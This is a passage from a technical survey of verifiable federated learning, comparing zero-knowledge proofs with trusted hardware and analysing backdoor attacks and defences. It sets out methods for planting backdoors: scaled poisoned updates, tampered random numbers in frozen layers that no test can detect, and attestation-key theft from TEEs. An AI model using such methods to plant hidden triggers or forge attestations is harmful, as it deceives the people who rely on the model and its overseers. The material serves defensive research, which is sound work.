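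Combining updates in protected hardware is fast. Rizzini and colleagues list a system that uses Intel's SGX to combine updates from 40 clients for VGG16 in 2.7 seconds, whereas zkFL took almost an hour to prove a sum for ResNet50.

Training in protected hardware is harder, because the protected areas on clients' devices are small. One system in the survey runs only the last layers of the network in the protected area. Another, *Sentinel*, trains outside the protected area and uses it only to record what the training program does, so the hardware doesn't protect the training itself. Sentinel adds about 1.5 seconds per client per round for a small image model.

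### Google's keyboard

Google uses protected hardware in Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones. Outsiders previously had few ways to check its servers, and *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) proposed trusted execution environments as a solution. The first application was finding new words that people type, in more than 900 languages according to InfoQ (2025). Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* states that outsiders can inspect all the server software that affects privacy. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes how the company has since extended the method to its Recorder app.

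By September 2026, Google was also training Gboard's models this way. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* describes the system, in which phones upload encrypted data that only programs allowed by the published policy can process. These programs and the one that manages the keys run in protected hardware. The phones no longer compute updates, because both training and aggregation take place on the server.

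Google reports that models train faster and are more accurate than under its previous system, with a stronger privacy guarantee that outsiders can verify. This compares two complete systems, so it does not measure how much the protected hardware itself slows training. The hardware limits model size. According to slides from a Google talk, published by USENIX (2026), the company's protected workloads run only on general-purpose processors, not on graphics cards or other accelerators. These workloads use a 4-billion-parameter model, and speed and memory become a serious problem above 20 billion parameters.

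Google built the system to protect privacy. A policy on who may read the data does not stop the company from changing a model after training but before it reaches the phones. To rule that out, each phone would have to verify that the training program signed the exact model being installed.

### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas through side channels, which are indirect signals such as timing or patterns of memory access. Guo and colleagues therefore designed VerifiableFL so that its protected programs hold no secrets and a separate security chip keeps the signing keys. An attacker who reads a program's memory learns nothing that would help forge a result.

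Physical attacks are a greater concern when the server itself is not trusted. In autumn 2025, researchers published three: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker places a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The processor always encrypts the same value at the same memory address in the same way, which an attacker can exploit by watching or replaying the encrypted data. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered signing keys that Intel processors use for attestation. TEE.fail works on current DDR5 memory, with equipment that costs less than $1,000.

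With such a key, a server can run any program it likes and sign an attestation for the published one. Clients would see a valid certificate, the right hash and their own nonce. Intel and AMD do not design their hardware to withstand attacks of this kind because they assume the machine is in a secure building, but a dishonest server operator controls that building. The protection is more convincing if an independent cloud provider runs the machine and the federated project's operator has no access to it.

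### Choosing between proof and hardware

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Protected hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Minutes to an hour per round | Seconds per round |
| Training | About 1,000 times the ordinary time for an adapter | Much faster, but limited by the protected area's memory and processors |
| Whom the client must trust | Whoever wrote and checked the circuit and the verification software, and in some systems whoever ran the trusted setup | The processor's manufacturer, whoever checked the program, and everyone with physical access to the machine |
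| How a server could cheat | By breaking the cryptography or exploiting a software flaw | By exploiting a software flaw, stealing a signing key or tampering with the machine |
| Checking years later | Possible as long as the cryptography holds | Depends on the manufacturer's certificates and services |

Rizzini and colleagues conclude that an attestation convinces only people who trust the hardware manufacturer, whereas anyone can check a proof. They also point out that an attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program does what its developers promise. Showing that requires a review of the program, and the circuit used in a proof needs the same kind of review.

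Ten hospitals that suspect their server can combine the two methods. Proving or hashing the sum of adapters is practical to compute, and the check remains reliable even if the server's owner tampers with the machine. The hospitals could use protected hardware on their own premises to check the training, although a dishonest hospital could then attack its own machine.

Sampling reduces the overhead further. Xia and colleagues describe a system that commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later repeats randomly chosen parts in protected hardware. It slows training by 11–36%, but for a 14-billion-parameter model it has to store 179–304 GB per 2,048 examples. And if an auditor repeats only 10 of 200 steps, a client that falsified just the last step goes undetected 95% of the time.

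Rizzini and colleagues judge verifiable aggregation "comparatively mature", but they find that verifiable training is still resource-intensive and rarely works for modern models. Only two of the systems they surveyed use cryptography to prove all of the clients' training, and both do so for tiny models. One is a simple statistical classifier, and the other is a small network that identifies irises from flower measurements. Proving that network's training, which makes 1,200 passes over 75 examples, requires 90,000 separate pieces of proof.

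They also estimate that a training step takes about 100 times as much work to prove as a forward pass. That estimate now looks too high for adapters. The original *zkLLM* took 803 seconds to prove a forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens. zkLoRA proved a complete adapter training step for a model of that size in 327 seconds, though on a graphics card with more memory. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would still take 38 days.

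## Why a correctly run procedure can still produce a backdoor

Let $P$ be the agreed procedure. It takes a starting model $w_0$, the clients' updates $U$ and some random numbers $\rho$, and produces the released model $w$. A complete set of proofs, covering every round and every list of participants, shows that

$$w = P(w_0, U, \rho)$$

Clients who worry about backdoors want a different statement. Writing ASR for the attack success rate, they want

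$$\text{ASR}(w, T, y^*) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every small trigger } T \text{ and every target } y^*$$

A circuit can check the equation, but the inequality applies to too many triggers for the circuit to try them all. A 4 × 4 patch of greyscale pixels in one corner of an image can take $256^{16}$ forms, about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

The equation would imply the inequality only if $P$ turned every permitted combination of inputs into a clean model. Federated averaging does not, because it averages the updates regardless of what they contain. Someone who can influence $U$, $\rho$ or $w_0$ can therefore produce a backdoor while the equation still holds.

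Even honest models can violate the inequality. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares backdoors with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make an ordinary model fail. Anyone can search for adversarial examples, whereas a backdoor in the paper's sense needs a secret key. Whether a model has a backdoor therefore depends partly on what its builders know, and no record of the training shows what they know.

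### One poisoned update in an honest average

Let $p_k = n_k/n$ be client $k$'s share of the training examples, so that the server computes $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k p_k u_k$. Suppose client $a$ has worked out a change $\delta$ that would add a backdoor to the current model. To make the average equal $\delta$, it submits

$$u_a = \frac{1}{p_a}\Big(\delta - \sum_{k \ne a} p_k u_k\Big)$$

Late in training, the honest updates are small and partly cancel, so the client can leave out the sum and submit $\delta / p_a$. The client that submitted +9.1 in an earlier example used this formula for one parameter.

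A limit on the length of updates blocks this version, but a patient attacker does not need to multiply its update. In each round, it can submit the plain difference between the model it wants and the current one. Let $b$ measure how much of the backdoor the model contains, from 0 to 1. The attacker adds $p_a(1-b)$ per round. If honest training would remove a share $s$ of the backdoor, the honest clients together subtract $(1-p_a)\,s\,b$. The two balance at

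$$b = \frac{p_a}{p_a + (1-p_a)\,s}$$

If an attacker has a tenth of the examples, $b$ settles at 0.18 when $s$ is 0.5, but at 0.92 when $s$ is 0.01. Real networks do not respond this evenly, but the formula shows why backdoors that rely on a trigger are hard to remove. Honest clients have no examples with the trigger, so $s$ is small. If $s$ is zero, $b$ gets 90% of the way to its final value in 22 rounds.

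### How these attacks have fared

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2020) introduced the idea of replacing the global model through a single update. Many of the backdoors it describes work without altering the input. For example, an image classifier might label every car with a racing stripe as a bird, or a keyboard might finish a certain sentence with the attacker's word.

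A single attacker participating in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to 100%. An attacker who controlled less than 1% of the participants could keep later training from erasing the backdoor. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, eight malicious ones achieved 50% success, while an attacker that only poisoned training data needed 400 to do the same. The attacker had no control over the aggregation in these experiments, so a check on the server would have passed every time.

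Results from more recent tests vary more. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 1–10% of them malicious. Each round used plain averaging over ten clients chosen at random, and attackers could not multiply their updates. In these tests, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack had little success on the tabular datasets Texas100 and Purchase100. Another attack reached a high success rate on Purchase100 at one setting, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed. Several attacks did work well on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets.

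Chen and colleagues also assumed that malicious clients cannot see honest clients' updates. That assumption is reasonable when the attacker is an outsider, but a dishonest server that receives individual updates can pass them to a malicious client. Protocols that make every client commit to its update before the server learns anything prevent this within a round, although the malicious client can still learn from earlier rounds.

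Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, tested a group more like the ten hospitals, with 20 simulated clients, four of them malicious. The success rates below are averages over three attacks, each run with 30% and with 50% of the malicious clients' data poisoned. The accuracy figures are for training without an attack.

| Aggregation rule | Success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Success, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
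|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 61.7% | 89.5% | 97.5% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 75.5% | 87.7% | 33.0% | 53.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 56.6% | 87.0% | 36.2% | 51.3% |
| Lockdown | 6.9% | 88.6% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
| AlignIns (their rule) | 2.2% | 88.6% | 0.6% | 63.5% |
| Perfect filter, for comparison | 2.1% | 89.5% | 0.6% | 64.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the geometric median did worse than no defence. A server could have proved that it applied this rule correctly, and the model would still have misclassified three quarters of the marked images.

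AlignIns performs almost as well as a filter that knows which clients are malicious. It compares the direction of each update with that of the global model, and the signs of the update's largest 30% of entries with the majority sign for each parameter. It then discards outliers and shortens the longest remaining updates. When clients had different kinds of data, one attack succeeded 47% of the time without the shortening, compared with 1.7% for the full rule. Lesaignoux and colleagues' provable filter also tests direction but restores the original lengths, so it may have the same weakness as AlignIns without shortening. Proving AlignIns would take a lot of computation because it needs comparisons for every parameter.

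*FedSurrogate* kept attack success below 2.1% in all its tests and wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of honest clients, compared with 31–32% for the closest comparably effective method. The paper describes filters like AlignIns as weak against Neurotoxin, an attack that hides the backdoor in parameters honest clients rarely change. Xu and colleagues measured less than 3% success for the same attack against AlignIns. Each team tested its own defence under its own settings, so clients can't infer from either result how well a new attack would work. Both defences also need most clients to be honest.

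### A backdoor in the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed, clean data and still plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

Their main example uses random Fourier features, a network with one hidden layer. For an input $x$, hidden unit $i$ computes

$$\phi_i(x) = \cos\big(2\pi (g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

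The procedure draws the entries of $g_i$ from the standard normal distribution and $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then keeps both fixed. Training sets only the output weights $v_i$. The model outputs yes or no according to the sign of $\sum_i v_i \phi_i(x)$.

A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector $\omega$ whose entries are mostly zero. It then draws each $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, in which $g_i \cdot \omega$ is always very close to a half-integer such as 0.5 or −1.5. If someone adds $\omega$ to an input, every cosine moves by half a turn, plus some number of full turns, and changes sign. The total and the answer therefore change sign too.

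For example, let $\omega = (1, 1, 0)$, $g_1 = (0.9, -0.4, 1.3)$ and $g_2 = (-0.2, 1.7, 0.4)$, with both $b_i$ equal to zero. The dot products of $g_1$ and $g_2$ with $\omega$ are 0.5 and 1.5. For the input (1, 2, 0), the hidden units give 0.81 and 0.31. For (2, 3, 0), which is the same input with $\omega$ added, they give −0.81 and −0.31. The answer flips regardless of which output weights training found, as long as the original total was not too close to zero.

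In three dimensions, anyone could find $\omega$ by trial. In high dimensions, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can tell the two kinds of model apart. For every efficient test $A$, an honest model $w$ and a tampered model $\tilde{w}$,

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde{w}) = 1] - \Pr[A(w) = 1]\big| \text{ is negligible}$$

The test is allowed to use all the weights, the training data, and even the random numbers $\rho$, so publishing $\rho$ after training does not expose the backdoor.

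The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. An efficient solution would let quantum computers solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers also relies on these lattice problems being hard.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The trainer draws weights that vary slightly more along a secret direction with few non-zero entries. The backdoor is undetectable if sparse PCA, the problem of finding such a direction in noisy data, is computationally hard.

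Both results have limits. The random Fourier backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get $\omega$. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The honestly trained version of this model is therefore already easy to fool. This reduces what the attacker gains, but a proof of training would still not detect the tampering.

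### The same attack in federated training

The theorem allows any efficient method for training the output weights, provided the resulting totals are not too close to zero. Federated averaging is one such method. Suppose the server draws the vectors $g_i$, puts them into the starting model and freezes them, and the clients train only the output weights. Even if all the clients are honest, their data is clean, and the server proves that it computed every sum correctly, the final model has a backdoor that no efficient inspection can find.

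In the experiments described earlier, backdoors in a starting model faded as the clients trained. Training cannot erase this backdoor because training never changes the vectors $g_i$.

Most federated projects train every layer, so each round moves the vectors a little. The backdoor fails once their products with $\omega$ drift too far from half-integers. Goldwasser and colleagues do not settle whether their constructions can survive such training. The danger is therefore clearest for designs that freeze part of a starting model supplied by the server. These include training adapters for a language model, although the theorem does not cover language models.

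### Three remedies

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to stop a trainer from choosing its random numbers: the verifier supplies them, the trainer proves that it sampled them correctly, or several parties generate them together.

In federated learning, the clients are the verifiers. If one client supplied all the random numbers, it could choose vectors that fit its own key. A single supplier therefore has to be one that everyone trusts, such as an outside auditor or a public source that publishes unpredictable numbers at set times. The clients and the server should settle the rest of the procedure before they learn the numbers.

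If the server generates the random numbers, it can prove that it applied an agreed generator to a short seed, but not that it used the first seed it tried rather than choosing from a million. Even so, the generator makes Goldwasser and colleagues' attack infeasible. If a network has 1,000 hidden units and each product with $\omega$ must lie within 0.01 of a half-integer, random vectors fit a given key with a probability of about $0.02^{1000}$. Trying many seeds is more useful for modest goals, such as getting an accomplice selected for a training round.

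Joint generation suits a group of clients best:

1. Each client picks a random string and publishes a commitment to it.
2. Once all the commitments are public, the clients open them.
3. Everyone combines the strings bit by bit, writing 1 wherever an odd number of strings have a 1.

For example, the XOR of the strings 1011, 0110 and 1100 is 0001. If at least one client chose its string at random and kept it secret until the others had committed to theirs, the result is random.

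A client can exploit the protocol by refusing to open its commitment when it dislikes the result. If the protocol continues without the missing strings, five colluding clients can choose among $2^5 = 32$ seeds. This doesn't help them plant a key, but they could get an outcome that should occur in 3% of rounds in about 62% of them. The slow function that martFL uses to pick its sample solves the problem, because nobody can know the result before the deadline for opening commitments.

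Clients with a seed can quickly generate a random starting model themselves, so they don't need a proof from the server. Zhou's protocol uses a simple version of this, in which two servers each contribute a seed.

Random noise that the server adds to the model to hide individual contributions is harder to handle, because it must stay secret from the clients, who could otherwise subtract it. The server can commit to a secret seed before the clients generate a public one, combine the two seeds, and prove in zero knowledge that the noise came from the combination.

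None of these remedies helps with a pretrained starting model, because a seed does not determine it. The clients have to trust whoever trained it or ask for a proof of that training, and such a proof is impractical for large models. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that verified training works only when the provider contributes computing power, and that the problem is considerably harder when the provider contributes expertise. A federated server often contributes both, since it may design the network and choose the starting model as well as combine the updates.

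### Later constructions

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) later extended undetectable backdoors to much more general networks, but it relies on a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs that is still far too slow to use. Bogdanov and colleagues write that even the honest models in that work must contain scrambled programs, unlike ordinary models.

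Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction works for deep networks and again changes only the random numbers. The first layer must be a frozen random matrix $A$ that compresses $n$ inputs to $m$ values. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The trainer picks a secret vector $z$ of 1s and −1s and draws $A$ to make $Az$ almost zero, so the inputs $x$ and $x + z$ produce nearly the same output.

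For example, with the single row (0.8, 0.3, −1.1) and $z = (1, 1, 1)$, the inputs (5, 2, 7) and (6, 3, 8) both give −3.1. This backdoor makes two different inputs look alike, which could defeat a system that matches or searches for similar records, but it does not switch an input to a label of the attacker's choice. For a matrix with 10 rows and 100 columns, the planted vector gave an output of length $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$, while the best vector that three search methods found gave 0.03.

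Here even a test with unlimited computing power beats guessing by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the guarantee needs strong compression. Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration compresses images of clothing from $n = 784$ pixels to $m = 256$ values. This gives $\sqrt{256/784} \approx 0.57$, so the theorem guarantees little for a network of that size.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) backdoored standard image classifiers by adding a sparse signal to the last layers of a finished model and covering it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 93.5–99.6% of the time, and accuracy fell by 1.5–8.5 percentage points. Three detection tools did little better than guessing, and fine-tuning removed the backdoor only in some cases.

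Choudhary and colleagues prove, assuming that sparse PCA is hard, that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from the same model with only the noise added. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that ordinary training would not produce a model with added noise. This matters in practice because a client that has the original model can see at once that someone has changed it.

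Eggen and colleagues strengthened a direction the network had already learned for telling two classes apart, and computed a trigger that pushes inputs along it. They changed only the output layer of the released model, and the backdoor survived five defences. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the backdoor is undetectable. They also argue that every trained network contains such directions, so an attacker only has to find one. If they are right, an honestly trained federated model contains them too.

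An inspector who sees only the finished weights has trouble with all of these constructions. A client that can check the whole procedure is in a better position:

| Construction | What the attacker changes | Would a proof of the whole procedure expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random numbers in the frozen layer | Only if it also covers where the random numbers came from |
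| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random numbers in the frozen first layer | Only if it also covers where the random numbers came from |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights of a finished model | Yes, unless the project started from the altered model |
| Eggen and colleagues | Output layer of a finished model | Yes, unless the project started from the altered model |

### What a proof still gains

An unchecked server can plant a backdoor alone. Zhu, Dai and colleagues did this to medical chatbots with only a secret round of fine-tuning at the end of training. If proofs cover every step and the clients generate the random numbers, the server must either find an accomplice among the clients or supply a tainted starting model to plant a backdoor.

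How much harder the proof makes this attack depends on who the clients are. If they are ten hospitals, the server's operator must bribe or hack one of them, and that hospital has to sign the poisoned update. If the backdoor is discovered years later, investigators can require each hospital to open its commitments and can repeat the affected rounds without the suspected hospital. A company that registers its own phone users can easily add fake clients, so the proof adds little protection there unless someone else controls registration.

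Proofs also make defences against malicious clients more useful. A proof that covers the filtering removes the need to trust the server to apply FedSurrogate or AlignIns, and the filter catches some of the poisoned updates that a proof of averaging would miss. These defences' published success rates may still be too optimistic, since a server can give its accomplices information that ordinary malicious clients lack.

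Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must assume it could contain a backdoor. Their theorems, however, concern tests of the finished model. If the random numbers are unbiased, the data is clean and a proof covers every step, the released model is a random draw from the models that honest training produces, and the trainer holds no backdoor key. Checking the procedure can therefore rule out a planted backdoor even when inspecting the weights cannot. In federated learning, clean data is the hardest of these conditions to establish, because only the client sees its own data.

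## Bounding and testing what a proof leaves open

Clients cannot see each other's data, so they need protection that works even when some of it is poisoned. They can agree on a training rule that limits the effect of a few bad updates. If the limit holds whenever the server follows the rule, a proof that the server followed the rule also proves that the limit holds. Clients can also test each new model, or try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one.

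### How far one client can move the model

The simplest such rule clips every update $u$ to a maximum length $B$:

$$\text{clip}(u) = \frac{u}{\max(1, \|u\|/B)}$$

With $B = 5$, the update (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (3, 4). Updates of length 5 or less stay the same. RoFL's norm proofs enforce a similar limit, but the server discards updates that exceed it instead of shrinking them.

A client with a share $p$ of the training examples adds at most $pB$ to the length of the average. If it submits a malicious update instead of an honest one, the next model changes by at most $2pB$ from what it would have been. The change is largest when both updates have length $B$ and point in opposite directions. If ten hospitals hold equal shares and $B = 1$, one hospital can change the model by at most 0.2. The same limit applies to several accomplices who together hold a share $p$.

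Over many rounds, the honest clients also start from a different model and so submit different updates. Let $D_t$ be the distance after round $t$ between the attacked model and the model that honest training would have produced. Suppose the honest part of a round multiplies the distance between two models by at most $c$. Then

$$D_{t+1} \le c\,D_t + 2pB, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D_T \le 2pB\,(1 + c + c^2 + \dots + c^{T-1})$$

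In the hospital example, the distance never exceeds 2 if $c = 0.9$. After 100 rounds, it can reach 20 if $c = 1$ and 522 if $c = 1.05$. Training a neural network can move two similar models further apart, and nobody knows $c$ in advance, so this formula may give no useful limit over many rounds.

A short distance doesn't rule out a backdoor either, because a small change in the right place can be enough to create one, so a useful guarantee has to be about the model's answers.

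### Certifying an answer with noise

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, give such a guarantee for federated learning. Their rule changes the server's step in each round:

1. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the previous model as usual.
2. If the new model is longer than a limit $C_t$, the server scales it down to that length.
3. The server adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter and sends the result to the clients. (In the last round, it leaves out the noise.)

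To classify an input, the user makes 1,000 copies of the final model, adds fresh noise to each, and takes a majority vote. If an attack moved the model only a short distance compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the attacked model closely resemble those of the clean one, so a label that wins by a wide margin wins with either model.

The certificate gives a radius $r$ for each input. If the attackers changed each poisoned example by a distance of less than $r$, the vote is the same as it would have been without the attack. Suppose $R$ identical attackers strike together in one round. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the vote shares of the winning label and the runner-up, after an allowance for sampling error. Then

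$$r = \frac{\sigma}{R\,a\,G}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(1-(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2\right)}{2\prod_t \left(2\Phi(C_t/\sigma)-1\right)}}$$

$a$ measures the strength of one attacker. It is the product of the attacker's weight in the average, the factor by which the attacker multiplies its update, its number of training steps, the step size and the share of its examples that it poisons. $G$ bounds how much the training gradient changes when an example changes, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The product in the formula is taken over the rounds after the attack.

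Xie and colleagues' settings for handwritten digits give an example of the certificate. One of 20 clients poisons 5% of its examples, trains for 30 steps of size 0.001 and multiplies its update by 10. The clients have equal weights, so $a = 0.05 \times 10 \times 30 \times 0.001 \times 0.05 = 0.00075$. The noise is $\sigma = 0.01$, and the limit in the attacked round is $C = 3$, which gives $G = \sqrt{2 + 2C + C^2} = \sqrt{17}$. If 70% of the copies predict the top class and 10% predict the runner-up, $r$ is about 1.29.

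If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the certificate covers turning one black pixel white, which is a change of length 1, but not adding a white 4 × 4 patch to a black background, which is a change of length 4. Two attackers instead of one would halve the certified radius, and so would an attacker that multiplied its update by 20.

Under the formula, the radius grows with every honest round after the attack, because each factor $2\Phi(C_t/\sigma)-1$ is below 1. In the example, however, $C_t/\sigma$ is at least 300, so the factor is almost exactly 1 and later rounds add almost nothing. To get a factor of 0.68, $\sigma$ would have to be as large as $C_t$. Since this digit model has 7,850 parameters, the noise vector would then be almost 90 times as long as the model's parameter vector.

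The guarantee also covers only an attack in a single round and requires a convex loss function, which rules out ordinary neural networks. Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression, a model with one layer. Their value of $G$ holds for two examples with the same label, but their attackers also change the labels. The radius therefore accounts for the altered pixels but not the altered labels, although the backdoor depends on both.

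Adding more noise increases the certified radius but lowers accuracy. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports that noise strong enough to stop one attack in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy by nearly half.

### Voting among separately trained models

Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, get a stronger guarantee without adding noise. They train many global models, each on $k$ clients chosen at random from the $n$ available, and combine the models' predictions on each input by vote. A malicious client can corrupt only the models it helps train.

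If $m$ clients are malicious, the share of groups without any of them is

$$s = \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

In the worst case, all the other models switch from the winning label to the runner-up. The winner's share falls by $1 - s$ and the runner-up's rises by $1 - s$, so the result does not change if the original lead was greater than $2(1-s)$. This holds for any attack and any kind of model. No better limit is possible without further assumptions about how the models are trained.

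With 1,000 clients, groups of ten and 20 malicious clients, $s$ is 0.816, so the lead must exceed 37 percentage points. A label that wins by 70% to 30%, a 40-point lead, is safe. A hospital that sees a lead above the threshold on an actual scan also knows that the models would have given the same answer without the attack, even if the scan carries a trigger.

Training a model on every possible group of clients would be impossible, so Cao and colleagues trained 500 models and allowed for sampling error. On handwritten digits with 20 malicious clients, the vote was correct and certified for 88% of test images. With 61 malicious clients, this share fell to zero. A single model trained by plain averaging has no certified accuracy once one client is malicious.

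For ten hospitals, the same formula shows how quickly the protection disappears as the groups grow. The last column assumes that the models vote unanimously.

| Hospitals per model | Models | Malicious hospitals tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 45 | 2 |
| 3 | 120 | 1 |
| 4 | 210 | 1 |
| 5 | 252 | 0 |

Any guarantee therefore requires training each model on data from fewer than half of the hospitals, which loses much of the benefit of training together. If each model uses only one hospital's data, the training is no longer federated.

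*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the clients into groups and trains one model per group, and the models vote on each prediction. If each client belongs to only one group, $m$ malicious clients can change at most $m$ votes, so a lead of more than $2m$ votes is safe. Five pairs of hospitals that vote unanimously can tolerate two malicious members, the same number as the 45 models in the table. But in a group of two, each hospital can subtract its own update from the sum to get its partner's, so secure aggregation doesn't hide their updates from each other.

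### Newer certificates

In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) combine the two ideas by training each model on a random sample of the examples and adding noise to both the training data and the test input. Their certificate covers an attacker that changes a limited number of training examples and adds a trigger to the test input, as long as each change stays within a limited distance.

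On a simplified task with only two digits, the method certified over 45% of test images when 2% of the training examples were poisoned. An earlier method that adds noise without sampling gave no useful certificate when more than 0.5% were poisoned. Each change could have a length of at most 1. On the full set of digits, assuming such a limit gave almost no advantage at a length of 2. The method also required training 10,000 models for digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

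*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a training method developed for privacy, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise at every step. This limits how much adding or removing a few examples can change the distribution of trained models. The framework combines this limit with a similar one for noise on the test input, but it too requires many trained models.

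Both methods assume that one party holds all the data, and both count poisoned examples. In federated learning, a malicious client can poison all of its data. If ten hospitals hold equal shares, one of them can poison 10% of the examples, five times the 2% in Rose and Oprea's result. The older guarantee of Cao and colleagues suits federated learning better because it counts clients.

### What it would take to prove these rules

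A certificate is valid only if the server followed the rule behind it. For CRFL, the clients may not need a zero-knowledge proof to check this. CRFL clips the averaged model and adds noise to it, so clients that have checked the sum with a homomorphic hash can do both steps themselves. To get the same result, they only need to use the same whole-number arithmetic and the same noise, which they can generate from a joint seed. They should reveal that seed only after everyone has committed to an update, because a client colluding with the server could cancel the noise if it knew it beforehand.

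If the server had to prove the clipping instead, the circuit would need, for each parameter, one multiplication to calculate the model's length and one range proof to show that the server rounded the scaled model correctly. At about 25 constraints per range proof, a model with 25 million parameters would need more than 600 million constraints per round. If the server clipped every client's update before averaging, it would need that many constraints for each client, so it takes less computation for clients to prove the length of their own updates.

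The voting method uses no filter or clipping, so the server only has to prove that it computed plain sums correctly. With 500 models and 1,000 clients in groups of ten, each client trains for an average of five models. But it has to check the sums for all 500, because it relies on all their votes. The clients also have to agree on a random seed for assigning the groups, so that the server cannot spread its accomplices over as many models as possible. The guarantee holds only up to a certain number of malicious clients, so it fails if the server can register enough fake ones.

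### Letting clients vote on each new model

Clients can also test models as they arrive. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), ten randomly chosen clients vote on each new global model. Each voter receives the new model and the last 21 accepted ones, and runs them all on its own data. For each model and class, the voter measures how often the model misclassifies images of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other images to that class. The voter then calculates how these error rates changed from each model to the next. If the latest change is an outlier compared with the earlier ones, the client votes to reject the new model. Five such votes are enough to discard it.

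In tests with 100 clients on CIFAR-10, the voters caught every attack and wrongly rejected 2–3% of honest models. When the server ran the same test alone on its own data, it wrongly rejected 11–19%. On handwritten characters from 3,550 clients, the voters made no mistakes, but when the history held 11 earlier models instead of 21, they missed every attack.

Andreina and colleagues also tried an attacker that knew about the test and shaped its update so that the model still classified the attacker's own ordinary images correctly. The voters missed 11% of these attacks in one of three settings and none in the other two. An attacker has difficulty passing a test on data it has never seen. But Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, object that a careful attacker can make a backdoored model do as well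 as an honest one on validation data. Their method, which compares how the clients' models respond to sample inputs, reached an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 97.6%. The server has to run it on individual updates, so it is unsuitable for secure aggregation or for a server that clients distrust.

The attacks on BaFFLe were relatively easy to detect. One made the model label cars in front of a striped background as birds. The other made it mislabel an entire class of characters, which any voter with ordinary examples of that class would notice. Neither used an artificial trigger. Per-class error rates are unlikely to reveal a backdoor that hardly affects accuracy, such as the one in DABS.

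BaFFLe also relies on the server to choose the voters, supply the earlier models and count the votes. Clients can replace this trust with random selection, hashes of the models on a bulletin board, and signed votes that everyone can count. Voters can still be dishonest, and according to Andreina and colleagues, a group of ten can tolerate at most three malicious voters if half of the honest ones misjudge the model. Each voter must also download about 200 MB of earlier models unless it has kept them.

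### Proving an evaluation score

A voter could prove that it tested the model honestly. In *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025), each client proves that the model's error on its data is below a public threshold, without revealing the error. For a small digit-recognition network, testing the model and generating the proof took 0.4–0.5 seconds, and the server verified the proof in about 0.3 seconds.

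These times are a poor guide to how long proving a real test would take. Commey and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit checks only whether a number is below the threshold, not whether it came from running the model, so a client could enter any low number. A complete circuit would have to include the whole forward pass, as *zkLLMPoT* does.

Even a complete proof would cover only the data that the client chose, and a dishonest client could choose easy examples.

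### Searching for the trigger

A client that has the model and some clean images can look for a trigger directly. Tools such as Neural Cleanse take each class $y$ in turn and search for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every image to it. Let $M$ be a mask that marks the pixels to replace and $\tau$ the pattern to put there. The search minimises

$$\sum_x \ell\big(f((1-M)\odot x + M \odot \tau),\, y\big) + \lambda \|M\|_1$$

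where $\odot$ multiplies matching pixels. The first term is the model's error when the correct answer is taken to be $y$, and the second penalises large patterns. In an honest model, turning every image into a given class should require a large change. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the tool reports a possible backdoor.

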